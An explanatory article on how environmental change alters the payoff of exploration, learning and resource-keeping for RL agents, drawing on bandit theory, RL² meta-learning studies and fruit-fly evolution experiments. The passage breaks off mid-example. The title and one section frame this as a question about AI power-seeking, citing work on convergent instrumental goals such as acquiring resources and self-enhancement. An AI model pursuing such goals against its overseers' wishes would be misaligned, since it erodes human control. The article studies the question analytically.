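# How changing environments affect the payoff of exploration, self-improvement and power-seeking in trained agents

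## What is a changing environment, and what is capability-seeking?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent can work on its current task, or it can prepare to do better later by gathering information, practising or collecting resources. Preparing usually means getting less reward now. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how long the gains last, which depends on how stable the agent's surroundings are.

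Suppose a delivery robot in an office building earns one unit of reward for each parcel it brings to the right desk. It knows one route that works, and it can either keep using that route or give up a morning's deliveries to explore the other corridors and build a map. A shortcut it finds could save time for years if the layout stays fixed, but may be blocked within days if workmen move the walls every week. The old route may be blocked too, and then a robot that never learned to explore is stuck. Moving the walls lowers the value of any one map and may raise the value of being good at making maps, and it is not obvious which effect is larger. It is also not obvious that a robot trained in buildings that keep changing would learn to explore them, even if exploring would earn it more reward.

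### Rewards, policies and the discount factor

The simplest setting for this problem is the bandit, which Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe as a room full of gambling machines. Each machine, or arm, pays 1 or 0 with a fixed probability that the player does not know. The player has a set number of pulls and loses only by wasting them on poor machines. The player exploits by pulling the arm that looks best so far, and explores by choosing an arm partly to learn more about it. The longer the game, the more the player should explore, because an early mistake about which arm is best can waste more pulls.

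A Markov decision process (MDP) adds states, which the agent's actions can change. At each step the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state. The probabilities of these outcomes depend only on the current state and the action, and are called the environment's dynamics. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts, so a unit of reward k steps away is worth γ^k now.

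The choice of γ can reverse what the agent should do. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with three paths. If only the next five steps count, the first path yields 6 and the other two yield nothing. If the run has no end and γ is 0.9, the first path is worth 16.2 and the other two are worth 59.0 and 58.5. The two cases have the same environment and differ only in the credit horizon, which is how far ahead training counts later reward in favour of an earlier action.

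All of this assumes that the probabilities do not change over time. Kaelbling and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and acknowledge in a footnote that it may be disappointing, since coping with changing environments is one reason to build learning systems.

### Kinds of change

In a changing, or nonstationary, environment, the rewards, dynamics or tasks change over time in ways the agent does not fully observe. A regime is the period between two changes. The change rate h is the probability, at each step, that a new draw replaces the relevant part of the environment.

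The effect of a change depends on what changes. If the post room starts to give a larger reward for urgent parcels, the robot's map is as good as before, but if a new wall changes the dynamics, the map is wrong. In *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020) refer to what changes as the scope of the change, which can also include the agent's observations (a broken camera) and its available actions (a broken wheel). They also distinguish drift, in which the environment can change only by a limited amount in a given time, from piecewise change, in which it stays fixed between sudden jumps. The change rate h describes jumps. Under drift, an old observation gradually becomes less useful.

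Old regimes may also come back. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt through a record of recent experience while their network weights stay fixed. For these agents, recurrence is a separate problem from novelty. After a one-way change, the agent should discard old evidence. But if the workmen put up the same partition every Monday, the robot should keep last Monday's map and know when to use it again. Run and Ding also classify changes by how easily the agent can detect them, from explicit announcements to shifts that show up only in delayed and noisy results. An agent that copes with announced changes may be relying on the announcement rather than detecting the change itself.

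Changes also differ in their cause. Khetarpal and colleagues call change passive if it happens whatever the agent does, active if it depends on the agent's behaviour, and hybrid if it is both. The workmen are an example of passive change. If co-workers learn to avoid the corridor the robot uses most, that is active change for the robot, and each time they adjust, the same action in the same place has a different result. Khetarpal and colleagues judged that a clear majority of experiments in the field used passive change, while hybrid change seemed the most typical of real applications. That is a reason for some caution in applying experimental results to agents that work among people.

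An environment can change so fast that, from the agent's perspective, it is stationary. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) illustrates this with a two-armed bandit. The first arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. The second arm is in one of two hidden states, one that always gives 1 and one that always gives 0, and at each step there is a probability q that a fair coin flip chooses its state again. At q = 0, a single pull of the second arm reveals its state permanently. At q = 1, the result of one pull doesn't help predict the next, so the second arm is equivalent to a fair coin and the best policy is to always pull the first arm, for an average reward of 0.8 per step. Someone who could see the hidden states would average 0.9, but no agent can see them. The paper therefore defines stationarity in terms of the agent's experience. A bandit is stationary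 if the rewards that follow a sequence of actions have the same distribution whenever the agent takes those actions. By this definition, the example is stationary at both q = 0 and q = 1.

A deeper objection to the idea of a changing environment is that any such environment is also a fixed one with something hidden in it. Khetarpal and colleagues show this by adding a clock to the state. Rewards and dynamics that used to depend on the time now depend on the enlarged state, by rules that never change, and the agent doesn't see all of that state. Such a problem is usually called a partially observable MDP. The building and the builders' schedule together form one fixed system, and the robot sees only the corridor in front of it. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, point to a related confusion over terms. In bandit research, "nonstationary"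 means only that the hidden state varies, and a varying state can still follow a process that probability theorists call stationary. Min and Russo would rather treat predictable differences, such as that between day and night, as context for the decision.

The redescription is correct, and it helps with proofs because a fixed system has well-defined long-run behaviour. But it does not give the agent the missing information. An agent with a clock in its state never visits the same state twice, so it has nothing to learn from unless there is some regularity in how things change. Khetarpal and colleagues remark that arbitrary change makes learning impossible. Describing the environment as changing makes that regularity explicit, and it identifies quantities, such as the change rate and the return of old regimes, that an experimenter can vary while holding the rest of the problem still.

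### Three things an agent can invest in

Capability-seeking means giving up immediate reward for something that helps later. A robot that happens to learn the corridors while delivering parcels at full speed is not capability-seeking, because it gives up no reward. There are three kinds of capability-seeking. The robot can gather information, as when it maps a floor. It can improve its own abilities, for instance by practising tight turns or getting quicker at mapping. Or it can keep resources in reserve and its options open, by charging its battery beyond today's needs or waiting near the lifts, from where it can reach any floor.

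Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists information, cognitive self-enhancement, resources and open options among the proposed "convergent instrumental goals", which are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Tarsney treats them all as ways of increasing an agent's power to achieve its goals. Here they are better kept separate, because environmental change affects them differently. A new wall, for example, makes an agent's map inaccurate but doesn't drain its battery. Pieces of information can also differ in how long they help predict future rewards, which Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, call information durability.

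### How long a benefit lasts

For a benefit that a change destroys, the arithmetic is short. Suppose an investment yields b units of reward per step while the present regime lasts and nothing afterwards. The chance that the regime is still in place k steps from now is (1 − h)^k, and reward at that distance counts γ^k. Adding up b(γ(1 − h))^k over all k from zero gives

b / (1 − γ(1 − h)).

The multiplier 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)) is the effective horizon, the number of steps' worth of benefit the agent can expect. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps at h = 0, about 50 at h = 0.01 and about 9 at h = 0.1. If the robot's map saves one unit per step but making it loses 30 units in missed deliveries, mapping is worthwhile in the first two cases but not the third. Rewards after the next change don't affect this comparison, because the robot will then be in the same position whether or not it made the map. At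 h = 0.001, the horizon is still about 91 steps. It shortens substantially once h approaches 1 − γ, the rate at which discounting already reduces the value of future rewards.

The formula works because discounting and risk have the same mathematical form. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) builds on earlier work by Sozou to explain that an agent facing a known, constant risk of losing all future reward should discount exponentially, and that γ can stand for the probability of continuing for another step. The probabilities of surviving two independent risks multiply, which gives γ(1 − h). *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same product, but there the chance of continuing depends on the state and the action, so the agent's behaviour lengthens or shortens its horizon.

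The agent often will not know h. Fedus and colleagues show that this uncertainty changes the shape of the discounting. If the agent's beliefs about h follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance that a benefit survives to time t is 1/(1 + kt), which falls much more slowly at long delays than the exponential curve for a known rate. With a mean rate of 0.1, a benefit has about a 17 per cent chance of lasting fifty steps. If the agent knew the rate was exactly 0.1, the chance would be under 1 per cent. The chance is higher under uncertainty because the environment may be a calm one. An agent unsure how fast its surroundings change therefore has more reason to invest for the long run than one certain that the rate equals the average.

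This does not apply to benefits that survive the change. Skill at mapping and charge in the battery both do, so their horizon stays at 100 steps however often the wall moves. A map of a layout that will return is an intermediate case, because it becomes useful again when that layout returns.

### Meta-learning and the example of RL²

In meta-learning, an agent trains on many tasks so that it learns to adapt within each one. Training across tasks is called the outer loop, and adaptation within a task is called the inner loop. The standard example is *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), which uses a recurrent neural network as the agent. The network's internal state carries memory from step to step.

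In training, the experimenters draw an MDP at random and let the network act in it for several episodes, which together they call a trial. At every step the network receives the new state, its own last action, the reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Its memory carries over between episodes but is reset for each new trial. The weights stay fixed during a trial. Between trials, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts them slowly to increase total reward over the whole trial. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximising reward over a run of episodes implicitly requires exploring as fast as possible at the start, so as to earn more in the rest.

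One test problem resembled the delivery robot's. A maze kept its layout and target for several episodes, and the agent received a reward for reaching the target and a small penalty for every step. The best strategy was to search efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target afterwards. On bandits with ten arms and a hundred pulls, RL² averaged 83.5 units of reward, although nobody had written an exploration rule into its network. Random pulling averaged 49.9, and an approximation of the Gittins index, a theoretical method that is optimal for endless discounted bandits, averaged 82.8.

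RL² faces a task that stays fixed for a whole lifetime, meaning all the steps it has in one draw of the environment, and its memory is cleared before the next draw. The robot among the workmen gets no such reset, so it keeps its memories from before the wall moved alongside what it has seen since. Run and Ding treat these as different tests. The first measures how quickly an agent adapts to a new task, the second whether it can tell which of its memories are still accurate, and an agent may pass one and fail the other.

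### What would pay and what training produces

The effective horizon, like Tarsney's argument about instrumental goals, concerns what would benefit an agent that pursues its ends competently. Training, however, makes small adjustments towards whichever of the agent's existing behaviours earned more reward, and reaching a policy with higher reward may require passing through many with lower reward. Even when there is a good argument that a behaviour would benefit the agent, whether training produces it is therefore an empirical question.

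*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) shows that trained agents can earn far less than a hand-written rule because they fail to explore. In its bandit, the first arm always pays 0.5. The others pay 0 on average, but some pay much more than 0.5, so looking for them is well worth it over a hundred pulls. The hand-written rule, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible value for each arm from current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest value. It earned about 123 units. Agents trained with RL² averaged 56, and four of the five training runs produced an agent that pulled the first arm every time and earned exactly 50.

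Norman and Clune trace the failure to the order in which the skills develop. An untrained network does not reliably return to an excellent arm after finding it, so exploring lowers its reward without any later gain, and training suppresses exploration. Without exploration, the network cannot learn to exploit what it finds. In a control condition that supports this explanation, they cut the safe arm's reward to 0, which makes the game strictly less generous, and RL² explored and did well. They also trained one policy to explore and another to exploit, and joined the two only afterwards. The combination earned about 128 on the original game, where the payoff to exploring was unchanged, so the training method determined whether exploration was learned.

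Duan and colleagues had found a milder case. With fifty arms and five hundred pulls, RL² scored 439 and the Gittins index scored 464. When they trained the same network to copy the index's choices, it matched the index's performance. So the network could represent the better policy, but reinforcement learning had not found it.

The mismatch can also go the other way. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained agents on tasks that ended with probability 1/n after each episode. They proposed that exploration would emerge if tasks repeat, the agent has memory, and training gives credit over a long horizon. Removing the repetition or the memory eliminated exploration. Shortening the credit horizon to a single episode should have done the same, because training then gave an agent no credit for learning things that would help in later episodes, but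 the agents in the bandit task kept exploring.

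## When does variation make learning better than a fixed rule?

Biologists have asked this question about animals for decades. An animal can inherit a fixed response, such as avoiding a certain smell, or the ability to learn which smells to avoid. In meta-learning terms, natural selection is the outer loop, which changes what animals inherit over many generations, and each animal's life is one run of the inner loop. Learning takes time and leads to early mistakes, and the nervous tissue it needs uses energy. Learning should therefore spread only where its advantage over the best fixed response outweighs these drawbacks.

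### Change between lifetimes and regularity within them

Environmental change can both promote and inhibit the evolution of learning, which Iturralde (2018), in *Transcriptomics of learning*, calls a paradox. *On the Evolution of Learning* describes the two extremes. In an environment that never changes, an inherited response works as well as a learned one and takes fewer resources. If the environment is completely unpredictable, there is nothing to learn, because the past carries no information about the future.

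In *Change, Regularity, and Value in the Evolution of Animal Learning* (1991), the behavioural ecologist David Stephens compared the timing of change with the length of an animal's life. He distinguished persistence between generations, the chance that the conditions parents faced still hold for their offspring, from persistence within a lifetime, the chance that what an animal learns early still holds later. Stephens concluded that learning is advantageous when conditions change between generations but are regular within each one, because an inherited response is then often out of date while an animal's own experience remains a good guide.

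An example with invented numbers shows how persistence within a lifetime and persistence between generations together determine whether learning wins. Suppose an animal eats 20 meals in its life and chooses each time between two foods, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The good food stays the same throughout a lifetime but can change between generations. An animal with a fixed preference that is right in a share c of lifetimes earns 20c on average. A learner picks at random for its first meal and then sticks to the good food, which earns it 19.5 on average. Learning wins if c is below 0.975, so even a modest amount of change between generations is enough. In a life of only two meals, the learner earns 1.5 on average, and learning wins only if c is below 0.75. If the good food instead switches at random before every meal, both animals earn 10 on average over 20 meals, and the fixed preference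 wins if learning has any drawback.

### Selection experiments with fruit flies

Researchers can test such predictions directly in fruit flies, which breed quickly. Iturralde describes an experiment from the early 2000s in which Mery and Kawecki kept flies under conditions that favoured learning, and after 14 generations the flies were measurably better at learning. The experiment used only one form of change, so it could not separate the effects of persistence between generations from those of persistence within a lifetime.

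Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, separately varied how fixed the best action is from generation to generation and how reliably a fly's experience indicates that action. Iturralde describes the design as follows. Female flies lay their eggs on agar, a jelly, flavoured with either pineapple or orange. The experimenters first add bitter quinine to one of the flavours. The flies then choose again where to lay, and the experimenters decide which flavour's eggs to rear for the next generation. If they nearly always rear the pineapple eggs, the best action is fixed, and a fly with an inborn preference for pineapple does well. If the quinine accurately marks the flavour to avoid later, experience is reliable, and a fly that remembers the bitter taste does well.

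Flies should learn from the quinine when it is accurate more often than their preferred flavour is the right choice. Suppose the quinine is accurate 70 per cent of the time. If pineapple is the right choice in 90 per cent of generations, flies should ignore the quinine and choose pineapple. If pineapple is right in only half of them, they should learn from the quinine.

*Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), a doctoral dissertation supervised by Stephens, reports that after 30 generations the interaction of the two quantities determined whether learning or non-learning evolved, as the theory predicted. A second experiment varied the reliability of smells and colours separately over 40 generations. Flies from populations in which smells were reliable became better at learning about smells than colours, and the reverse happened where colours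 were reliable. So selection can affect what an animal learns about as well as whether it learns.

A larger follow-up used nine combinations of the two quantities, with twelve populations of flies in each. Iturralde took flies from the populations that had evolved under constant change and highly reliable experience, and tested them in a T-shaped maze with odours that had played no part in their evolution. These flies still learned better than the controls, so they had apparently evolved a general ability and not just a better memory for bitter fruit. Iturralde also found differences in the activity of immune genes and took them as evidence of a trade-off between learning and immunity. The evidence for this trade-off is mixed, because earlier studies of flies and bumblebees had found that good learners had stronger immune responses.

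These experiments are good evidence about causes because the researchers set the patterns of change themselves and watched what evolved. *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) describes the literature of direct tests as still small and notes that theorists mean markedly different things by "change". Further work on the same flies is no longer possible because the evolved populations were lost when Dunlap's laboratory shut during the pandemic, according to the laboratory's web page, *experimental evolution of cognition* (Cognition on the Wing).

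### Can learning pay without change between generations?

Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, show that learning can evolve without change between generations, which most models since Stephens have treated as necessary. In their model, an animal meets a large number Ns of situations, each with its own correct response, and these stay the same across generations. The animal has room in memory for only m responses. It can fill g of these places with inborn responses, which are always correct, and leave the rest for responses that it learns and later forgets.

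Learning is useful here because situations come in blocks. The animal meets only a few situations for a while, then moves on to another block. Suppose there are 1,000 situations in blocks of five, and the animal has ten places in memory. A correct inborn response scores 1, a learned response 0.9 and a guess 0.5. If all ten places hold inborn responses, they cover 1 per cent of what the animal meets, and it averages about 0.505. If all ten are free for learning instead, the animal remembers any situation it has met in the last ten steps. As long as blocks change slowly, it recognises the current situation about 89 per cent of the time and averages about 0.86.

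Dridi and Lehmann's result adds another reason for learning and is consistent with Stephens's reasoning. An inherited rule can fail because it is out of date, or because the environment is too complex for any rule the animal could inherit. Learning still requires regularity within a lifetime. If blocks change at every step, the animal rarely meets a situation again before forgetting it, so the free places in its memory are of little use.

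Even in a varying environment, information can also fail to be worth using, because some mistakes do far more harm than others. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, by Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, models a jellyfish that can either swim hard all the time, in case a predator is near, or sense touch and flee only when it seems necessary. Predators come and go, but if missing one is usually fatal and needless swimming only wastes some energy, a jellyfish with poor senses does better to swim constantly. A jellyfish that does use its senses should be biased towards fleeing, and an animal with good senses may still disregard much of what they detect. The model leaves out learning, so it bears on the question only indirectly, but it suggests that predicting whether a flexible policy beats a fixed one requires knowing how harmful each kind of error is, as well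 as how much the environment varies.

Another drawback of learning is that it takes time. *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2016) includes opportunity costs among the factors that predictions about learning should consider. For an agent with a limited lifetime, the opportunity cost of the time spent learning can be calculated exactly.

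### How many pulls is it worth spending on an unknown arm?

*Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) uses a two-armed bandit with a lifetime of T pulls. One arm always pays 0. The other pays μ plus random noise with standard deviation σl. The mean reward μ is drawn at the start of each lifetime from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σp, then stays fixed until the lifetime ends. A larger σp therefore makes the environment vary more between lifetimes, and a larger σl makes μ harder to learn within one.

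On average the uncertain arm loses 1 per pull, so the best fixed rule is to take the safe arm every time, for a total of 0. A learner instead pulls the uncertain arm n times, forms an estimate μ̂ of its mean, and spends the remaining T − n pulls on whichever arm looks better. Its expected total is

V(n) = −n + (T − n) · E[μ; μ̂ > 0].

The first term is the reward the agent loses by exploring. The expression E[μ; μ̂ > 0] is the average of μ over all lifetimes, counting μ as 0 in lifetimes where the estimate μ̂ is not above 0, because the agent then takes the safe arm. It is the agent's expected gain per pull after exploring.

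To calculate it, start with the estimate. The best estimate is a weighted average of −1, which is what the agent expected beforehand, and the mean of the n rewards it has seen. The observed mean gets the weight σp²/(σp² + σl²/n), which is larger when lifetimes vary more, when rewards are less noisy and when the agent has made more pulls. Seen from the start of a lifetime, the estimate the agent will end up with is itself a normal random quantity, with mean −1 and variance

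s² = σp⁴ / (σp² + σl²/n).

The number s measures how far the agent's experience is likely to move its opinion. With no pulls it is 0, and with very many it approaches σp. Since μ̂ is the average value of μ given what the agent has seen, μ̂ can replace μ inside the expectation. The standard formula for the part of a normal distribution above zero then gives

E[μ; μ̂ > 0] = s · φ(1/s) − Φ(−1/s),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(−1/s) is the probability that a standard normal quantity falls below −1/s. The agent should choose the n that makes V(n) largest, and the answer may be zero.

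The following illustrative figures are calculated from these formulas with σl = 1. Lange and Sprekeler do not report them. Each entry is the expected total reward V(n) over a lifetime.

| Exploratory pulls n | σp = 1, T = 20 | σp = 1, T = 100 | σp = 2, T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.52 | 1.49 | 5.12 |
| 2 | −1.22 | 2.27 | 4.40 |
| 3 | −2.09 | 2.17 | 3.26 |

With σp = 1, the uncertain arm is better in about 16 per cent of lifetimes. Pulling it once lowers the expected reward of that pull by 1 and raises the expected reward of each later pull by only 0.025. In a lifetime of 20 pulls, the gain over the remaining 19 is 0.48, which is less than the loss, so the agent should never explore. In a lifetime of 100 pulls, the agent can use the information for longer, and the best n is 2. With σp = 2, the uncertain arm is better in about 31 per cent of lifetimes, and sometimes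 much better. One pull then adds 0.32 to the expected reward of each later pull, so it is worth making even in a lifetime of 20 pulls.

There are two reasons not to learn in this model. If σp is very small, the safe arm is almost always the right choice, so the agent has nothing to gain from checking. The second reason applies in the first column of the table, where an agent with 20 pulls would gain 0.58 by exploring if a single pull revealed μ exactly. Because rewards are noisy, it cannot learn enough in 20 pulls and should stick to the fixed rule. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that the behaviours to fix in advance include those that always work and those that are too complex to learn within a reasonable part of a lifetime.

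This is clearer with more noise. When σp = 1 and σl = 3, the agent needs nine pulls to learn as much as it did from one before. In a lifetime of 100 pulls, no amount of exploration is worthwhile. Exploration becomes worthwhile only when the lifetime reaches about 370 pulls, where the best n jumps from 0 to 9. Smaller amounts are worse than either. Two pulls, for example, lose about 1.5 on average, because the agent gives up reward and gets too little information to act on. So a small change in the task can move the best amount of exploration from none to a good deal.

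The exact boundary depends on the formula's simplifying assumption that the agent chooses n in advance. A more flexible agent could stop after one very bad reward or continue after a promising one. It would lose less by exploring, and exploring would be worthwhile in some shorter lifetimes too.

### What trained agents did

Lange and Sprekeler then trained RL² agents on the same bandit to test whether meta-learning would produce the theory's recommended policy. They trained 400 networks on a grid of values of σp and σl, and gave each network the elapsed time in its lifetime as an input. To measure exploration, they tested them on bandits in which the uncertain arm's mean was always −1, so every pull of that arm counted as exploratory.

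The results closely matched the theory, and training largely produced the behavior that would earn the most reward. In one part of the grid, the networks explored and then settled on the better arm. In the other part, they took the safe arm every time, even in lifetimes when the other arm was better. The boundary between the two behaviors was sharp and moved as predicted, with longer lifetimes making learning worthwhile at higher levels of noise. In networks that learned, internal activity settled into one of two patterns depending on which arm was better, while in the others it always settled into the same pattern.

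They agreed less well near the boundary. Lange and Sprekeler chose values for which learning was slightly better than not learning and trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting points. The networks split into one group that never tried the uncertain arm and another that explored by widely varying amounts. When the researchers moved the task further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks adopted a similar strategy.

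The explanation is that, as in the example with noisy rewards, a little exploration earns less than either none or a lot. The reward therefore has two peaks, and training that works by small adjustments tends to climb the nearer one. Some networks end up with a fixed rule even though learning would earn more in their environment. The training procedure may also have contributed, because it began with a discount factor of 0.4, which gives almost no credit for rewards more than a few steps away, and raised it to 0.999 over the course of training. The average amount of exploration across a group of such networks would be misleading, because hardly any of them may explore close to that amount.

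Simulated evolution gives similar results. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (Kozielska and Weissing, 2024) simulated populations of 1,000 animals, each with a small inherited neural network that predicted how nutritious a food was from a cue such as its colour. An animal could spend the first part of its life sampling foods and adjusting four of the network's connections. It spent the rest choosing among five foods at a time. Animals that gathered more energy had more offspring. The relation between cue and nutritional value changed by a small or large amount every 1, 10 or 100 generations, but never within a lifetime.

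When small shifts came every 100 generations, networks that could not learn chose as well as those that could, because natural selection kept their inherited preferences up to date. The networks without learning also gathered more energy, since they spent no time sampling. When large shifts came every generation, they did no better than chance. Kozielska and Weissing also let the length of the sampling period evolve. It fell to zero under rare and small shifts, and settled at a median of about 17 steps in a lifetime of 500 when the environment changed every generation. In a lifetime of 50 steps, learning evolved less often. Where it did evolve, the animals sampled for fewer steps but for a larger share of their lives.

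More variation between generations made learning more likely to evolve. But where learning survived, how much the animals learned hardly depended on how often or how far the environment had shifted. Kozielska and Weissing suggest that once a population learns well, it no longer relies on inherited preferences to follow the changes, so the size of the changes stops mattering.

Getting learning started was also difficult in these simulations. A population of random networks initially gains nothing from sampling, so the sampling period can shrink to zero before the networks can use it. Norman and Clune's agents stopped exploring for much the same reason. Kozielska and Weissing avoided the problem by fixing the period at 20 steps for the first 10,000 generations. Even so, populations in some environments evolved very different amounts of learning under identical conditions, and often those that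 learned less also gathered less energy. Learning also evolved less easily when only a narrow range of foods was nutritious, although choosing well matters most then. This is probably because most of the foods an animal sampled were worthless and gave it little information about where the good ones were.

### Longer lifetimes and more ambitious exploration

In a bandit with one unknown arm, the agent can choose only how much to explore. Lange and Sprekeler therefore also trained RL² agents on a six-by-six grid with three kinds of reward. A small reward was in the same place in every lifetime. A medium reward could be in any of five places, and a large one in any of eleven places further from the start. The agent could not see the rewards and had to walk into them. Each time it collected one, it returned to the starting corner. The rewards did not move during a lifetime.

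Agents trained with short lifetimes walked back and forth to the small reward and never looked for anything else. With longer lifetimes they began to search for the medium reward, and with the longest they searched for the large one. After finding it, they took a shorter route to it than they had used while searching. When too little time was left to reach the large reward again, they went to the small one. The tasks were equally varied in every case, so the differences in behavior came from how long the agents had to use what they found.

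Lange and Sprekeler also tested agents on longer and shorter lifetimes than those in training, and reward per step fell as the mismatch grew. The agents' strategies still depended on the lifetime they had trained with, so an agent trained for short lifetimes did not explore more widely when it had more time. Lange and Sprekeler see a problem for robots that train in simulation and must then adapt to a real body before they damage it. Training for quick adaptation means training with a short lifetime, which favours agents that explore too little to find the best policy or do not learn at all.

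In all of Lange and Sprekeler's tasks, as in Kozielska and Weissing's simulations, the environment varies between lifetimes but stays fixed within each one, so the change rate h is zero during a lifetime. Greater variation between lifetimes therefore makes learning more attractive without making the agent's observations go out of date, as change within a lifetime would. Lange and Sprekeler did not study that case, but they suspect that the time over which a changing environment stays similar to its own past would have much the same effect as the lifetime does in their model. If so, faster change within a lifetime would act like a shorter lifetime and could make a fixed rule the better choice again.

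## How does change alter the worth of a piece of information?

Change affects information more directly than the other things an agent can invest in, because a map or a test result can go out of date. Decision analysis, the applied study of choice under uncertainty, has a standard way to measure what an observation is worth, which Ronald Howard set out in *Information Value Theory* (1966). It compares the best an agent can expect if it chooses after seeing a signal with the best it can expect if it chooses without one:

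value of information = E[max over actions after the signal] − max over actions without it.

In the first term, the agent takes the best action for each signal it might see, and E averages over those signals. In the second, it must choose one action before seeing any signal. The difference is never negative, because the agent can ignore the signal. It is zero if the agent would take the same action after every possible signal, however much it learned. The formula leaves out what the agent gives up to get the signal, so an observation is worth making only if its value is larger than that loss.

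### One test of an uncertain arm

The numbers in this example are invented. A safe arm always gives a reward of 0.6. A risky arm gives a reward of 1 when it is good and 0 when it is bad. A fair coin flip decides which it is at the start, and between consecutive steps there is a probability h that a new flip decides again. The agent does not see the flips. Its discount factor γ is 0.95.

Without a test, the agent takes the safe arm and gets 0.6. If the risky arm has just given a reward of 1 in a test, it will give 1 again with probability 1 − h/2, because half of the new flips leave it good. If it has just given 0, the agent takes the safe arm. For the next step alone, the test is therefore worth (0.4 − h/2)/2, which is 0.2 at h = 0, 0.15 at h = 0.2 and 0 at h = 0.8. At h = 0.8 the observation still helps to predict the next reward, since the risky arm has a 60 per cent chance of giving 1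 after a success and a 40 per cent chance after a failure. But neither chance gives an expected reward above the safe arm's certain 0.6, so the observation doesn't improve the agent's choice.

Over a longer run, let G be the expected extra reward, compared with always taking the safe arm, for an agent that has just seen the risky arm pay 1. If the arm pays on the next step, the agent gains 0.4 and is in the same position again. If the arm fails, the agent loses 0.6 and, in this first version, goes back to the safe arm for good. So

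G = γ[(1 − h/2)(0.4 + G) − (h/2) · 0.6],

which gives

G = γ(0.4 − h/2) / (1 − γ(1 − h/2)).

The test yields an average reward of 0.5, which is 0.1 less than the safe arm, and it finds a good arm half the time. One test is therefore worth −0.1 + G/2. This value falls from 3.7 at h = 0 to about 0.88 at h = 0.2 and about 0.04 at h = 0.6, reaches zero at h ≈ 0.65, and is −0.1 at h = 0.8.

Change affects both the numerator and the denominator of this formula. The denominator comes from the effective horizon, with h/2 in place of h because only half of the flips turn a good arm bad. At h = 0.2, the multiplier falls from 20 steps to about 7, and the numerator falls from 0.4 to 0.3 because the agent can no longer be sure that a good arm is still good.

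### When a failed arm becomes worth another try

At h = 0, one test settles the matter for good. A bad arm stays bad, and pulling it again would waste 0.6. When the arm can change, it can also recover, and n steps after a failure the chance that it is good is

p = (1 − (1 − h)^n) / 2.

Waiting makes a retest more likely to succeed but delays the benefit. At h = 0.2, the chance of success is 10 per cent on the next step, 24 per cent on the third and 37 per cent on the sixth. If the agent could retest only once, it would lose about 0.30 on balance by retesting on the next step, but gain 0.12 on the third or 0.49 on the sixth.

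To find the best wait, let F be the expected extra reward for an agent that has just seen the arm fail and will retest n steps later. Then

F = γ^n [p(0.4 + G) + (1 − p)(F − 0.6)],

and G changes to γ[(1 − h/2)(0.4 + G) + (h/2)(F − 0.6)], because a failure now leads to a later retest. Solving the two equations for each n and keeping the n with the largest F gives the figures below. A test here means a pull of the risky arm when the safe arm has the higher expected reward.

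| h | Worth of one test, no retests | Best wait before a retest | Worth with all retests | Tests per 100 steps in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.70 | never retest | 3.70 | 0 (one test ever) |
| 0.05 | 2.32 | 13 steps | 2.80 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 6 steps | 1.72 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 5 steps | 0.82 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 5 steps | 0.13 | 15 |
| 0.8 | −0.10 | never test | 0 | 0 |

As change speeds up, each observation is worth less, but more observations can be worth making. At h = 0.2, about half of the total value comes from retests. They only partly make up for the loss, since the total value falls with every row of the table. Above h ≈ 0.65, retests don't help, because if a first test is not worth making, a later one isn't either. These results don't show whether total exploration rises and falls this way in other models.

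### Thompson sampling and the two coins

The calculation above needs an exact model and only works for very small problems. Practical bandit algorithms use simpler rules, and many of these don't account for information durability, Liu and colleagues' term for how long an observation will be useful. In a fixed environment every observation is infinitely durable, but in a changing one, durability can differ from arm to arm.

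Thompson sampling, the hand-written rule that earned more than RL² in Norman and Clune's bandit, does not account for these differences. It draws a value for each arm from the agent's current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Draws for an arm the agent knows little about vary widely, so the arm sometimes gets a high one and the agent tries it. The agent therefore chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best one, so the method is also called probability matching. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) mentions this name and proves limits on the method's regret, meaning its shortfall from always making the best choice. These limits depend on how uncertain the agent is at the start about which action is best.

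That is sensible to depend on if the best action stays the same. Liu and colleagues use a game with two coins to show what can happen when it changes. Heads pays a dollar and tails pays nothing. The first coin lands heads 99 per cent of the time. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails, and at each step there is a 99 per cent chance that a new coin from the bag replaces it. The player knows all of this but does not see the replacements. Tossing only the first coin earns 99 cents a step on average.

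Thompson sampling earns at most 75. Its draw for the first coin is always 0.99. Its draw for the second is either 0 or 1, and because a replacement is so likely, it is 1 with probability at least 0.99 × ½ = 0.495. So the algorithm tosses the second coin on at least 49.5 per cent of steps. That coin lands heads with probability at most 0.505, whatever the player has seen, and the expected payoff is at most

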